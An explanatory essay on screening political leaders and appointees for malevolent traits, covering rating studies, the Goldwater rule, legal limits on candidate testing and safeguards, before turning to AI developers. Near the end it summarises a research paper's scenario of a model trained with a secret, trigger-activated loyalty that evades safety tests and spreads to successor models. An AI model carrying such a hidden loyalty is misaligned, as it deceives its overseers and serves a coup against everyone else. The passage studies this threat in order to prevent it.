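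For a malevolence screen, Factor 1 matters most, but historians agreed about it least. Agreement between two raters was .31, so the average of four raters would have a reliability of about .64, by the averaging formula given earlier for colleagues' ratings. Six presidents had only one rater. The high average on Factor 1 is also hard to interpret, because the questionnaire's makers designed it for relatives, friends and acquaintances, who tend to rate generously. Historians who never met a president may judge him more harshly, which would widen the gap.

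The measures of success are also ill suited to screening. One of them, a formula for presidential greatness, gives a president credit for the number of years the country was at war under him, so a president could score higher by prolonging a needless war.

### Scholars rate candidates around the world

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) extended the method to 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. After each election, researchers asked scholars who studied the country's politics to rate the candidates. About one in five responded, more than 1,800 scholars, with an average of 6.3 per candidate. The questionnaire had only two items for each trait, for example, whether the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive".

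Nai and Toros classed 14 of the candidates as autocrats because political and media observers often described them that way. All 14 were right-wing leaders who had won national power, among them Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán, Donald Trump and Narendra Modi. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4, and its last column is calculated from the study's other averages.

| Trait | 14 autocrats | 59 other right-wing candidates | 84 left-wing and centrist candidates |
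|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 1.87 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.62 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 1.99 |

These scores measure how scholars perceive politicians and are not diagnoses. The scholars placed themselves slightly left of centre on average, at 4.4 out of 10. They rated ordinary right-wing candidates 0.68 points higher on psychopathy than left-wing and centrist candidates. The gap between autocrats and ordinary right-wing candidates was smaller, at 0.50 points. The right-wing candidates may really have been more callous, or the scholars may have disliked their policies, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

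Among the 14, the scholars agreed most about Trump and least about the Italian politician Matteo Salvini, whose ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.27 points per trait. With six raters, a spread that wide gives the average rating a standard error of about half a point, as large as the difference in psychopathy between autocrats and other right-wing candidates. This error shrinks when groups of leaders are compared, but not when someone judges a single candidate.

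### How deeds and dislike affect ratings

Suppose a political scientist rates a president as callous because he ordered police to shoot suspected drug dealers. A researcher then reports that callous presidents are more likely to order killings. The finding is circular because the rating was based on the killings. The scientist may be right about the president, but no one could have used the rating to predict the killings.

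Lilienfeld and colleagues tried to keep opinions of a president's performance from influencing ratings of his personality. They asked raters about the years before he took office. They also repeated the analysis without eight historians who had rated both personality and performance, and again with two British surveys. The main results barely changed without those historians and were broadly similar with the British surveys. These checks make it less likely that one historian's opinion shaped both sets of ratings. However, British scholars read many of the same biographies as American ones, and historians describing a president before he took office already know how his presidency ended.

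Nai and Toros note that the scholars rated personality without being asked who was an autocrat. They also argue that political bias in such ratings is easy to overestimate, and report that students' ratings of selected politicians closely matched the experts'. But students and experts follow the same news, so they could make the same mistakes. According to Jewish Currents, Dimsdale raised a similar doubt about the Nuremberg inkblot tests, asking whether anyone who knew a record came from a Nazi war criminal could interpret it dispassionately.

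Adding more raters does not remove a bias that most of them share. Suppose left-wing scholars give a candidate an average of 3 for callousness and right-wing scholars give him 2. A panel that is 80 per cent left-wing will average 2.8 whether it has 10 members or 1,000, and a panel that is 80 per cent right-wing will average 2.2. Researchers should therefore publish separate averages for raters of different political views. If a candidate's own supporters also rate him as callous, dislike is unlikely to explain the rating.

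### Profiles from text and language models

Another approach is to score a leader's words. The psychologist David Winter had two coders count references to power per 1,000 words in presidents' inaugural addresses. The coders agreed closely, but speechwriters draft most such speeches, and a politician who wants to seem kind can ask for kinder speeches.

Language models make text analysis much cheaper. Peters and Matz (2024) asked ChatGPT to infer Facebook users' personalities from their posts. Its estimates had an average correlation of about .29 with the users' own questionnaire answers. The relationship is real but weak, and the study tested normal personality traits in ordinary people, not dark traits in politicians.

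Cao and Kosinski (2024) obtained much higher correlations for public figures, from .78 to .88, using only the way an earlier model, GPT-3, represented those people's names. But they were predicting how members of the public perceived them. A model trained on news and commentary will reflect a politician's reputation, including any mistakes in it.

In February 2025, one blogger asked ChatGPT to rate 40 leaders on 14 characteristics, such as sadism and paranoia, using only what was known before each took power. Hitler, Stalin and Idi Amin scored highest, and the blogger reported a moderate to high relationship between the scores and later conflict. Bashar al-Assad, who went on to devastate Syria, did not score very highly. The scores could reflect hindsight, because the prompt also asked for notes on what each leader did in office, and the model had learned about the leaders' traits and their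 actions in office from the same histories. For example, information about the war could have raised Hitler's sadism score.

A fair test would use candidates who have not yet taken office. Researchers could fix the model and the scoring rule, score every candidate in a set of elections, seal the results, and compare them years later with the winners' conduct. No published study appears to have done this. Until one does, a model's profile of a politician is best treated as a summary of what people have written about that politician.

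### The origin of the Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists' caution about judging politicians dates largely from the 1964 presidential election. *Fact*, a small American magazine, asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 called him unfit, 657 called him fit, and 571 said they did not know enough to answer. The magazine put the 1,189 figure on its cover and printed many of the psychiatrists' comments. Some called him paranoid or compared him to Hitler, although they had never examined him.

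Those 1,189 were about half of the psychiatrists who replied but fewer than a tenth of those asked, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. Goldwater lost the election, so nobody can check the prediction. He sued for libel, and in 1968 a jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. He later served three more terms in the Senate.

In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association (APA) adopted the Goldwater rule. Under the rule, APA members may discuss psychiatric questions in general with the public, but may not offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation to speak. The same section of the ethics code gives psychiatrists a duty to contribute to the community and to public health, and critics of the rule often appeal to that duty.

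Two months after Trump's first inauguration, the American Psychiatric Association reaffirmed the Goldwater Rule, which says that members should not give professional opinions about the mental state of anyone they have not personally evaluated (*APA Reaffirms Support for Goldwater Rule*, 2017). Its ethics committee made clear that psychiatrists also break the rule if they use their professional expertise to comment on a politician's speech, mood or behaviour, even without offering a diagnosis. In *A Professional Association’s Complicity with Tyranny*, published in Bioethics Today, a critic objected that the association had "radically expanded" the rule and tried to silence people who were not diagnosing anyone.

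### Whom the rule binds

The rule binds only the association's members. The association can reprimand or expel them, but it cannot take away a medical licence. Other professions have their own positions:

- The American Medical Association tells doctors not to make clinical diagnoses of public figures they have not examined, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*.
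- A president of the American Psychological Association, which represents psychologists, supported the rule and said that psychologists should not diagnose a living public figure in the media without an examination.
- The American Psychoanalytic Association has no equivalent ban. Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017) quotes a speaker who called such a diagnosis "unprofessional and alarming but not an ethical violation".

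The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule can still affect people who are not members. Bandy Lee, a forensic psychiatrist, edited *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump*, a 2017 collection of essays by mental health professionals. Yale ended her unpaid teaching post in 2020. A letter from the head of her department cited breaches of the rule, although she had left the association years before. A federal court later dismissed her lawsuit against the university.

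The dispute continued into 2026. In May, MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026) reported that a group of physicians had declared the president unfit and called for his removal, a step only officials and Congress can take. Lee alleged that Trump had since shown more grandiosity and outbursts of rage, citing his public statements, including images he had posted of himself with God and a threat to destroy Iran. Later that month, the physician Timothy Lesaca revisited the rule for a medical readership in *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence* (2026).

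### Silence or warning

Defenders of the rule argue first that remote diagnoses are unreliable. Politicians perform in public, and psychiatrists who watch them on television don't know their medical history, what drugs they take or how they behave at home. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2018) replied that an interview is often not the best evidence, and that records and people who know the person can be more accurate. Raters can score even the PCL-R from files alone if the files are good enough. Examining someone in person doesn't guarantee agreement either, since two people who examined the same man at Nuremberg disagreed about him. The defenders' argument is strong against diagnosing a disorder, which requires knowledge of private symptoms, but weaker against describing a trait that appears repeatedly in public.

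They also argue that an unexamined politician has not consented to being assessed, and that calling a disliked leader mentally ill insults the many people with mental illnesses who harm nobody. Lee's side can reply that politicians accept scrutiny when they seek power. This addresses the objection about consent, at least for public conduct, but not the objection about stigma.

The worry about partisanship is harder to dismiss. *Fact* ran its poll during an election campaign. If psychiatrists could freely comment on candidates' mental health, each party would find some to denounce the other side, and the public might stop trusting psychiatrists. In the Soviet Union, psychiatrists declared political dissidents mentally ill, and the state locked them in hospitals. Those psychiatrists examined their victims, so a rule requiring examination would not have prevented the abuse.

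Lee and her allies base their case on a duty to warn. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lee argues that psychiatrists have a similar responsibility to the public when a leader is dangerous. The association rejects the comparison because a president is not the psychiatrist's patient. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law responds that a lung specialist could publicly criticise a president for discouraging masks during the pandemic, yet a psychiatrist who called the same behaviour disordered would break the rule.

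The association is right that Tarasoff creates no legal duty here. The moral argument can be made without the case, but it depends on whether psychiatrists know something that voters do not. A therapist in a Tarasoff case has heard a threat in private, whereas a psychiatrist watching a president on television sees the same footage as everyone else and can add only expertise. No study shows that psychiatrists predict a leader's harmful decisions better than historians or former colleagues do.

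### Judging conduct without a diagnosis

Lee's supporters often say that they are assessing danger, not diagnosing. The distinction is sound, because most people with a mental disorder are not dangerous and a dangerous leader may have no disorder. But the rule still covers an APA member whose judgement of danger is a professional opinion about the person. The table applies the 2017 reading to statements about an invented president.

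| Statement by an APA member who has not examined her | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|
| "She has a narcissistic personality disorder." | Yes |
| "As a psychiatrist, I can tell from her speeches that she lacks empathy." | Yes |
| "Some callous people stay calm in a crisis." (a general remark, not about her) | No |
| "She dismissed three officials who reported torture." | No, if it is offered as a fact and not as psychiatric evidence |

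The last statement is probably the most useful to voters, because they can check it and her supporters can dispute it without arguing about psychiatry. People can use such facts to judge how dangerous she is by asking what she has done, how often she has done it, what powers she now has and who could stop her. If she has twice ordered police to fire on peaceful crowds and has replaced the commanders who objected, a diagnosis would add little to the case for limiting her control of the army.

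Journalists, judges and legislators can make this kind of assessment, and psychiatrists' ethics codes don't prevent them from doing so. Opponents may invent incidents or leave out context, so each claim needs a source and the leader needs a chance to reply. The assessment works better for a leader seeking re-election than for a newcomer, because a callous newcomer with good self-control may never have had the power to do anything that would appear in the record.

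## Deciding who may screen and protecting those screened

Anyone can publish a leader's record, but a compulsory test requires a law. In the United States, such a law would probably fail for federal elected offices. Employers and security agencies have much more freedom to test the people they appoint.

### Qualifications for elected office

The US Constitution sets the qualifications for serving in Congress. A representative must be at least 25, have been a citizen for seven years and live in the state that elects them. Adam Clayton Powell Jr. of New York met these qualifications when he was re-elected in November 1966. But a House committee found that he had diverted House funds to himself and others and filed false expense reports, and the House refused to seat him. In Powell v. McCormack (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the House may judge only whether a member meets the qualifications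 in the Constitution. The House could not add honesty as a qualification, though it could have seated Powell and then expelled him by a two-thirds vote.

In 1992, Arkansas voters approved a less direct method, a rule that kept long-serving members of Congress off the ballot but still let supporters write in their names. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *U. S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton* (1995). The majority held that states cannot add qualifications for Congress, and cannot avoid this limit by using a ballot rule designed to handicap a class of candidates. They relied on the principle that the people "should choose whom they please to govern them".

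A law that kept people with high psychopathy scores off the ballot would work much like the Arkansas rule. Neither case concerned the presidency, but the Constitution lists a president's qualifications similarly, so the reasoning probably applies there too. Adding a personality test would therefore take a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A law that made candidates publish a test result but let everyone run might have a better chance, though candidates could still challenge it as an invasion of privacy.

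### Drug tests for candidates

States set the qualifications for their own offices, but the Constitution limits how they check candidates. In 1990, Georgia began requiring candidates for governor, judge, state legislator and several other posts to submit a certificate showing they had passed a urine drug test. Three Libertarian nominees sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1 in Chandler v. Miller (1997).

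The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, treats the urine test as a search. The Fourth Amendment normally allows a search only when officials suspect a particular person. The Court had made exceptions for railway workers after accidents and for customs officers who intercept drugs, but Georgia could not show any concrete danger and admitted it had no evidence of drug use among its officials. The test was also easy to evade, because candidates chose the date within a 30-day period and most drug users could abstain long enough to pass. The Court also said the press and public already watch candidates closely.

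Chief Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, replied that a government need not settle for such vague scrutiny. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court Rejects Testing Candidates for Drugs* reports that state and federal officials had argued that nobody is required to run for office. The result is also odd, because schools may drug-test pupils who play sport but states may not test would-be governors. Dery's *Are Politicians More Deserving of Privacy Than Schoolchildren?* attacked this line of rulings, as its title suggests.

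Supporters of a malevolence test fear a much greater danger than Georgia did. Rehnquist's reply also strengthens their case, since public scrutiny can miss callous people with good self-control. But they have no data linking leaders' scores to catastrophic decisions, and candidates can fake their answers on the questionnaires. A compulsory blood sample would probably count as a search, but a questionnaire may not. The Court left open whether states may require a general medical examination.

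The Supreme Court of the Philippines reached a similar result on different grounds in *Social Justice Society v. Dangerous Drugs Board* (2008). Aquilino Pimentel, a senator seeking re-election, had challenged a 2002 law that required candidates to take drug tests. The constitution sets five requirements for senators: citizenship, voter registration, literacy, age and residence. The court unanimously held that Congress could not add a sixth, without deciding whether the test invaded candidates' privacy.

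The same judges upheld random drug tests for employees, partly because the law protected the people tested. Trained staff had to confirm a positive result with a second test, only people who needed the result could see it, and employers did not have to report it to prosecutors. Malevolence screening has no comparable second test, so copying the confidentiality rules would provide only part of that protection.

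### Indonesia's seven-hour examination

Indonesia's constitution requires a president to be mentally and physically able to do the job, and since 2004 presidential candidates have had to pass an examination by doctors. The election commission (KPU) described the first examination in its *Technical Guidance for the Evaluation of the Mental and Physical Competence* (2004). It took about seven hours at the central army hospital in Jakarta. Candidates signed forms consenting to the examination and allowing the doctors to send the result to the commission. They spent 90 minutes on the MMPI and 60 on a psychiatric interview, and doctors also checked their heart, lungs, eyes, hearing and nerves. The doctors then met and declared each candidate either able or unable to do the job.

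The grounds for failing a candidate include psychosis, serious neurosis and "personality complex", evidently a translation of personality disorder. The guidance defines this as a rigid personality that causes the person to malfunction or suffer. A callous candidate who is successful and content might not meet the definition.

The best-known person to fail was Abdurrahman Wahid, a Muslim cleric and former president who had suffered several strokes and was nearly blind. The guidance disqualified anyone whose corrected distance vision was worse than 6/18, which means having to stand 6 metres away to read what a normal eye can read at 18. Agence France Presse's *Gus Dur loses appeal against health ruling* (2004) reported that Indonesia's Constitutional Court and Supreme Court had both rejected challenges to the health rule in April 2004. Wahid failed the examination in May. The commission said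 his health, and particularly his poor vision, made him incapable of leading the country, according to the Jakarta Post's *Gus Dur rejects peaceful settlement* (2004). He sued the commission, the health ministry and the doctors' association for nearly $110 million, according to VOA's *Indonesia's Wahid Files Lawsuit Over Election Disqualification* (2004).

Wahid had already governed for 21 months with very poor sight before parliament voted him out in 2001. That record, good or bad, was better evidence of his ability to govern than an eye test. He could not use his own doctors' opinions to contest the result, because the rules made the official team's finding final.

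In the same election, the commission accepted Wiranto, a retired general whom UN-backed prosecutors in East Timor had charged with crimes against humanity. Wiranto denied the allegations, which remain unproven because no court tried him. Doctors conducting a medical examination can reject a candidate for bad eyesight, but they have no way to consider allegations like these.

Indonesia still uses the system. Antara's *KPU capres cawapres tak lolos tes kesehatan dinyatakan TMS* (2023) reported that a medical team of 69 people examined the presidential candidates before the 2024 election, and that anyone who failed was ineligible. In 2004, the election commission had picked its doctors from people proposed by the Indonesian Doctors Association. But in VOI's *IDI*, the association said that the commission had not yet involved it in the 2024 examination. If the body that accepts or rejects candidates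 can also change who examines them, the doctors' independence depends on that body's good faith.

### Iran's Guardian Council

Iran vets candidates for a different purpose. Its Guardian Council decides who may stand for president and parliament, and the constitution says that a president must be trustworthy, pious and loyal to the republic's principles, among other things. Under the constitution, the Supreme Leader appoints six clerics to the council, and parliament elects six jurists from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Supreme Leader also appoints.

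In 2013, Iran's Guardian Council barred Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani from running for president, although he had already served two terms. In 2021, it approved 7 of the almost 600 people who had registered. The approved candidates disagreed about policy, but by choosing who could run, the council had decided which disagreements voters could settle.

An outsider can check whether Wahid could read an eye chart but not whether a candidate is pious enough. A malevolence score depends on people who choose the raters, decide which complaints to believe and set the cut-off, even though being a number makes it look more like the eye chart. If a ruler appoints those people, he can use the screen to exclude his rivals and certify himself. This is a good reason not to give any institution the power to keep candidates off a ballot on grounds of character.

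### Removing a president who cannot serve

Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, which the states ratified in 1967, allows others to declare an American president unable to do the job. The process works as follows:

1. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet tell the leaders of Congress in writing that the president is unable to discharge the powers and duties of the office. The vice-president immediately becomes acting president.
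2. The president can reply that no inability exists and take the powers back, unless the vice-president and a cabinet majority repeat their declaration within four days.
3. Congress then usually has 21 days to decide. The vice-president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both houses agree that the president is unable to serve.

No one has ever used Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. One obstacle is that cabinet members owe their jobs to the president. The amendment therefore lets Congress create some "other body" to take the cabinet's place. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic representative, has proposed one more than once, including in 2017 and 2020. His 2020 bill would have created a commission of doctors and former senior officials chosen by both parties' leaders in Congress. The commission could have examined the president, which would have met the Goldwater rule's requirement of an examination.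 If the president refused, the commission could have taken that into account. Congress has never created such a body. A president could veto a bill to create one, and the vice-president would still have to agree that the president was unable to serve.

A commission of this kind would be a poor defence against malevolence, because a cruel president may be able to do the job. A president in a coma is unable to serve, but one who orders police to shoot peaceful protesters may understand the order, its consequences and the objections to it. If doctors declared such a president unable to serve, they would be turning a moral and political judgement into a medical one.

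Some forms of dementia make people callous, and a president who had changed in this way might be both dangerous and unable to serve. But psychologists regard dark traits as fairly stable, so a malevolent president was probably much the same before the election. Impeachment suits such a president better than removal for incapacity because it deals with specific acts. It is also easier in one respect, since it needs only a simple majority in the House, followed by two-thirds of the Senate.

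### Parties and volunteers

A political party can test would-be candidates without giving the state any new power. In Britain and many other parliamentary democracies, parties choose their own candidates, and someone who dislikes one party's conditions can join another or stand as an independent. Since the early 2000s, the British Conservatives have put would-be candidates through an assessment centre they developed with the occupational psychologist Jo Silvester. It tests skills such as communication and critical thinking, but a party could add interviews with candidates' former staff. American parties have less control because voters in primary elections usually choose the candidates.

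The party's motive is a problem because it might forgive a ruthless candidate who wins votes, and a leader could use the assessment to keep out critics. It would help if an outside assessor reported to a committee the leader does not appoint, and if rejected applicants could appeal to party members from another region.

Candidates can also volunteer evidence. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, let reporters read more than 1,000 pages of his medical records. Althaus and Baumann note that candidates for powerful posts have an incentive to provide credible signs of trustworthiness, and if most did so, voters might wonder about those who refused.

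A candidate who volunteers for screening can take a test privately several times and publish only the best result. If the test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, a malevolent candidate has a 20 per cent chance of passing on one attempt and, if the errors are independent, a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five. Voluntary results are therefore weak evidence unless candidates announce the test in advance and agree that the assessor will publish the result, whatever it is.

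### What employers may ask

American employers can test job applicants more freely than states can test candidates for office, but Congress has restricted some methods. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff. It exempts government employers, some security and drug companies, and some investigations of theft. The ban also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge honesty, but not written honesty tests. It might well cover a brain scan sold as a lie detector, but it is less clear whether it would cover one marketed as a measure of callousness.

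In Karraker v. Rent-A-Center (2005), three brothers who worked for a chain of rental shops challenged its promotion tests, which included 502 questions from the MMPI. The company said it used the answers only to measure personality, not to diagnose anyone. But a federal appeals court held that the MMPI was a medical examination because its designers meant it at least partly to reveal mental illness. The Americans with Disabilities Act therefore restricts when an employer may use it.

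| Method | Before a job offer | After a conditional offer | Once in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | Mostly illegal | Mostly illegal | Mostly illegal |
| Clinical test such as the MMPI | Illegal | Legal if everyone entering that kind of job takes it | Only if job-related and necessary for the business |
| Questionnaire on ordinary personality traits | Usually legal | Usually legal | Usually legal |
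| Ratings by former colleagues | Usually legal | Usually legal | Usually legal |

The table covers private employers under federal law, and some states are stricter. Scoring applicants on the PCL-R is probably a medical examination too, because the checklist measures a clinical condition. A company that wants to use it should first make a conditional offer, then assess everyone it appoints to that kind of post.

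Government agencies can ask broad questions. In NASA v. Nelson (2011), 28 contract workers at the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected to a background check that asked them about treatment for drug use and asked their references about their honesty, emotional stability and general conduct. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some right to informational privacy, but it unanimously upheld the check because the questions were reasonable for an employer and a federal law limited who could see the answers.

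Courts give even less help to people refused a security clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine refit facility after the Navy denied him clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might betray secrets is a job for the agencies. If a government added a malevolence screen to its clearance process, a wrongly flagged person might have no appeal outside the executive branch.

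The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. European regulators apply the ban to recruitment too, so an employer could not use AI to judge from an applicant's face whether she felt sorry for an accident victim. The ban probably would not cover software that scored her written answers, because text is not biometric data, but the Act classes recruitment AI as high-risk and imposes duties such as human oversight. The Act also bans using AI to predict, solely from someone's profile or personality traits, whether they will commit a crime.

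### Objections to judging traits

That last ban reflects a common objection to screening, that people should be judged by their actions, not their traits. Althaus and Baumann concede that a test may discriminate unfairly against people for innate characteristics they cannot change. They reply that employers already select for intelligence, which is also partly innate. A better reply is that losing a powerful job is not a punishment. An airline that turns away a pilot with poor eyesight is not blaming him for it. This argument is strong for a handful of powerful posts, but weaker if the test result also affects the person's chances of getting ordinary jobs. It also requires a reliable test, and no existing test predicts harm as reliably as an eye test predicts trouble reading instruments.

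Privacy is easier to protect. High stakes can justify close scrutiny of someone who will control dangerous technology, just as they justify intrusive checks for security clearances, but the questions should still be relevant. For example, the PCL-R has items on promiscuity and short marriages, and an assessor can learn whether a candidate threatens subordinates without asking about either.

Stigma can end a candidacy even when the label is mild. In 1972, Senator Thomas Eagleton, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, left the race 18 days after his nomination because reporters had learned that he had received electroshock therapy for depression. He remained in the Senate for another 14 years. "Malevolent" is a far worse label than "depressed", and most people a screen flags may not deserve it. Confidentiality helps, but results leak, and a famous candidate's sudden withdrawal would start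 rumours. It is safer for assessors to report what a candidate did, such as concealing two safety incidents, and never write down a label such as "psychopath".

A test's mistakes will harm some groups more than others. Althaus and Baumann note that autistic people tend to have less of some kinds of empathy but are no more malevolent than anyone else. A screen that relied on an empathy questionnaire could wrongly flag many of them. Assessors can fix this by measuring cruelty or exploitation directly.

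Another kind of inequality remains even if the test works equally well for everyone. Althaus and Baumann cite research that finds dark traits are more common in men. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government screens 500 men, 4 per cent of them malevolent, and 500 women, 1 per cent of them malevolent, using a test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity.

| Group | Malevolent people flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person is malevolent |
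|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16 of 20 | 48 of 480 | 25% |
| Women, same cut-off | 4 of 5 | 50 of 495 | 7% |
| Women, higher cut-off | 2 of 5 | 7 of 495 | 25% |

With the same cut-off, a flagged woman is much less likely to be malevolent than a flagged man. A higher cut-off for women can make a flag equally accurate for both sexes, but the test then misses most malevolent women and wrongly flags a far larger share of men than of women. When the base rates differ, no choice of cut-offs for an imperfect test can equalize both the accuracy of a flag and the error rates. American employers can't use a higher cut-off for women, because a 1991 civil rights law forbids different cut-offs by sex or race.

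Supporters can fairly answer that boards relying on instinct already make more mistakes about some groups than others, and nobody counts them. An auditor can at least measure a test's errors, but this helps only if employers record the results for each group and let an outsider examine them.

### When a state calls its critics mad

People fear that governments will use psychiatry against their opponents because governments have done so, above all in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s. Some psychiatrists there diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a form of schizophrenia that supposedly developed slowly and might show no obvious symptoms. Doctors could count a dissident's plans to reform society as delusions. The diagnosis allowed the authorities to dismiss a critic's opinions and lock him up without a public trial.

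Petro Grigorenko was a Soviet general who campaigned for human rights. In August 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent examined him and found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where psychiatrists declared him ill a few months later. He spent about five years in confinement. Semyon Gluzman, a Ukrainian psychiatrist, studied the evidence without meeting Grigorenko and concluded that he was sane. A court sentenced Gluzman to seven years in a labour camp and three years of exile. American psychiatrists who examined Grigorenko in 1979, after he had left the country, also found no mental illness. In 1983, the Soviet psychiatric society resigned from the World Psychiatric Association, which was likely to expel it.

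A democracy that builds a screening agency can't be sure who will control it in 20 years, so the designers should assume that a bad government will inherit it. A tyrant doesn't need a personality test to imprison a rival, but a test can make the persecution look scientific. This risk remains even if supporters of screening are right that the Soviet Union's abuses are weak evidence of what a democracy would do, since the Soviet Union had neither independent courts nor a free press.

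On that assumption, the most important protection is to limit the consequences of a result. If the worst outcome is being denied one particular post, a corrupt assessor can do some harm, but he can't send anyone to a hospital or a camp. Grigorenko's case also shows why a second opinion needs protection, since the authorities had an honest finding in August and were free to look for another.

### Safeguards for a screen

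A screen for appointed posts should include at least these protections:

- Consent: The employer describes the assessment in the job advertisement, so that people can decide not to apply. A signature on the day means little, because refusing would cost the person the job. Indonesia's candidates signed a form, but the alternative was not to run.
- Notice: Candidates learn which kinds of conduct the assessors will examine and how the employer will use the findings. The assessors can keep test items and the timing of covert checks secret.
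- Independent assessors: At least two people assess each candidate separately. Neither works for the person who wants the post filled, and an employer who dislikes their conclusion cannot replace them. For a government post, rival parties could each choose one. Regulators could keep a list of approved assessors, much as they already check the fitness of bank directors.
- Appeal: The candidate sees the reasons and the evidence, apart from details that would identify a frightened witness, and can answer them before anyone decides. A different panel hears the appeal and can consider other experts' opinions.
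- Limits on data: The employer uses the findings for one appointment and keeps them apart from ordinary personnel files. It deletes interview notes and test answers after a fixed period, once any appeal is over, and gives nothing to other employers, political parties or the police unless a court orders it. Anonymous totals can stay, so that researchers can check the error rates.
- Grounds based on conduct: A test score can start an inquiry but cannot be the reason for a rejection.

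As an example of the last rule, suppose a candidate to run a weapons laboratory scores high for callousness. The assessors interview ten former colleagues and find nothing worse than bluntness, so they disregard the score. A second candidate scores low, but three people from different departments describe how he threatened staff who reported accidents, and two of his emails support their accounts. The rejection letter can describe those threats, and he can dispute each one. If the letter gave only a personality score, he could dispute only the general accusation that he is a bad person.

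## Applying screening to frontier AI developers

AI companies can use many safeguards on their staff that governments can't use on candidates for office. They can investigate applicants before hiring them, monitor employees at work and require two people to approve a dangerous step. By late 2026, the leading American developers were doing more of all three, but mainly to catch spies.

### Proposals to test staff and leaders

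In 2024, Jamie Harris included staff at AI laboratories in his list of people to screen. He was most optimistic about testing people before hiring them, because it is easier to reject an applicant than to dismiss a colleague. He thought a start-up could also test people before promoting them to its top management. In the online discussion that followed, Clare Diane Harris argued that leaders of organisations developing transformative AI should face at least as much scrutiny as people with security clearances. She said there was a precedent for testing the brains of people in more powerful jobs, because trainee pilots often have an EEG to check for epilepsy. She also said there isn't enough evidence that the pilots' test is useful, so the precedent is better evidence that employers would accept a brain test than that the test would work.

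Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the business school IMD, made a similar case about company heads in *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), which IMD published days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Watkins argued that narcissism and overconfidence can help an ordinary technology company grow, and that failure there usually means lost investments. He thought AI should be treated more like a weapon of mass destruction, and noted that the US military already screens the people who control such weapons. He offered an illustrative test of 40 statements in eight groups, and claimed that the first three groups (poor impulse control, mistrust and lack of empathy) would be enough to keep dark personalities away from decisions about AI's future.

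The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Watkins's proposal less than it seems to, because the nuclear programmes screen for unreliability, not callousness, and they don't cover the president, whose position is more like a chief executive's. Watkins says that his test is not a real instrument and that trained psychologists would carry out the actual assessment. Even as an illustration, its questions target the wrong traits. A callous executive with good self-control could answer the questions about impulsiveness honestly and lie about whether he focuses only on his own interests. Other questions are about panic attacks and thoughts of suicide, which would count against kind people with anxiety or depression.

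### Theft, hidden loyalties and a malevolent chief executive

Theft is the most familiar danger. NDTV reports that in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Someone who steals for money or out of loyalty to a country may have no unusual dark traits.

Hidden loyalties are a newer worry. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describe how a few people might use advanced AI to seize power. A coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their work, the plotters would need only the systems to obey. One way to arrange that is to give a model a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve everyone but covertly serves one person. It might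 happen like this:

1. Someone with control over training teaches the model to favour that person, and to behave normally unless a rare condition is met.
2. The model passes its safety tests because the testers never produce the condition.
3. The company and the government come to rely on the model, perhaps in the armed forces too.
4. The company uses the model to help build its successors, and the loyalty passes to them.
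5. The person gives the signal, and many systems act for him at once.

The scenario requires far more capable AI than existed when the paper appeared, and a government that relies on AI systems it has not properly examined. The culprit could be a lone engineer or a chief executive who orders the change. Either would need patience and deceit, so a test for callousness combined with self-control would be more useful for preventing this than for preventing theft, although a fanatic with no dark traits might do the same thing for his cause.

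Checks designed to find spies would not stop a malevolent chief executive, who already has lawful access to the company's secrets and doesn't need to steal or hide anything. He can rush out a dangerous model, drive out the staff who object, or sell to a government that will use the technology for torture.

### Vetting in 2026

In an early June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help AI companies protect their most advanced models. Mondaq reports that the agencies had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, and that the help could include vetting the companies' personnel.

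About a week later, the government took a much blunter approach. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order made no distinction between long-established researchers and strangers. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

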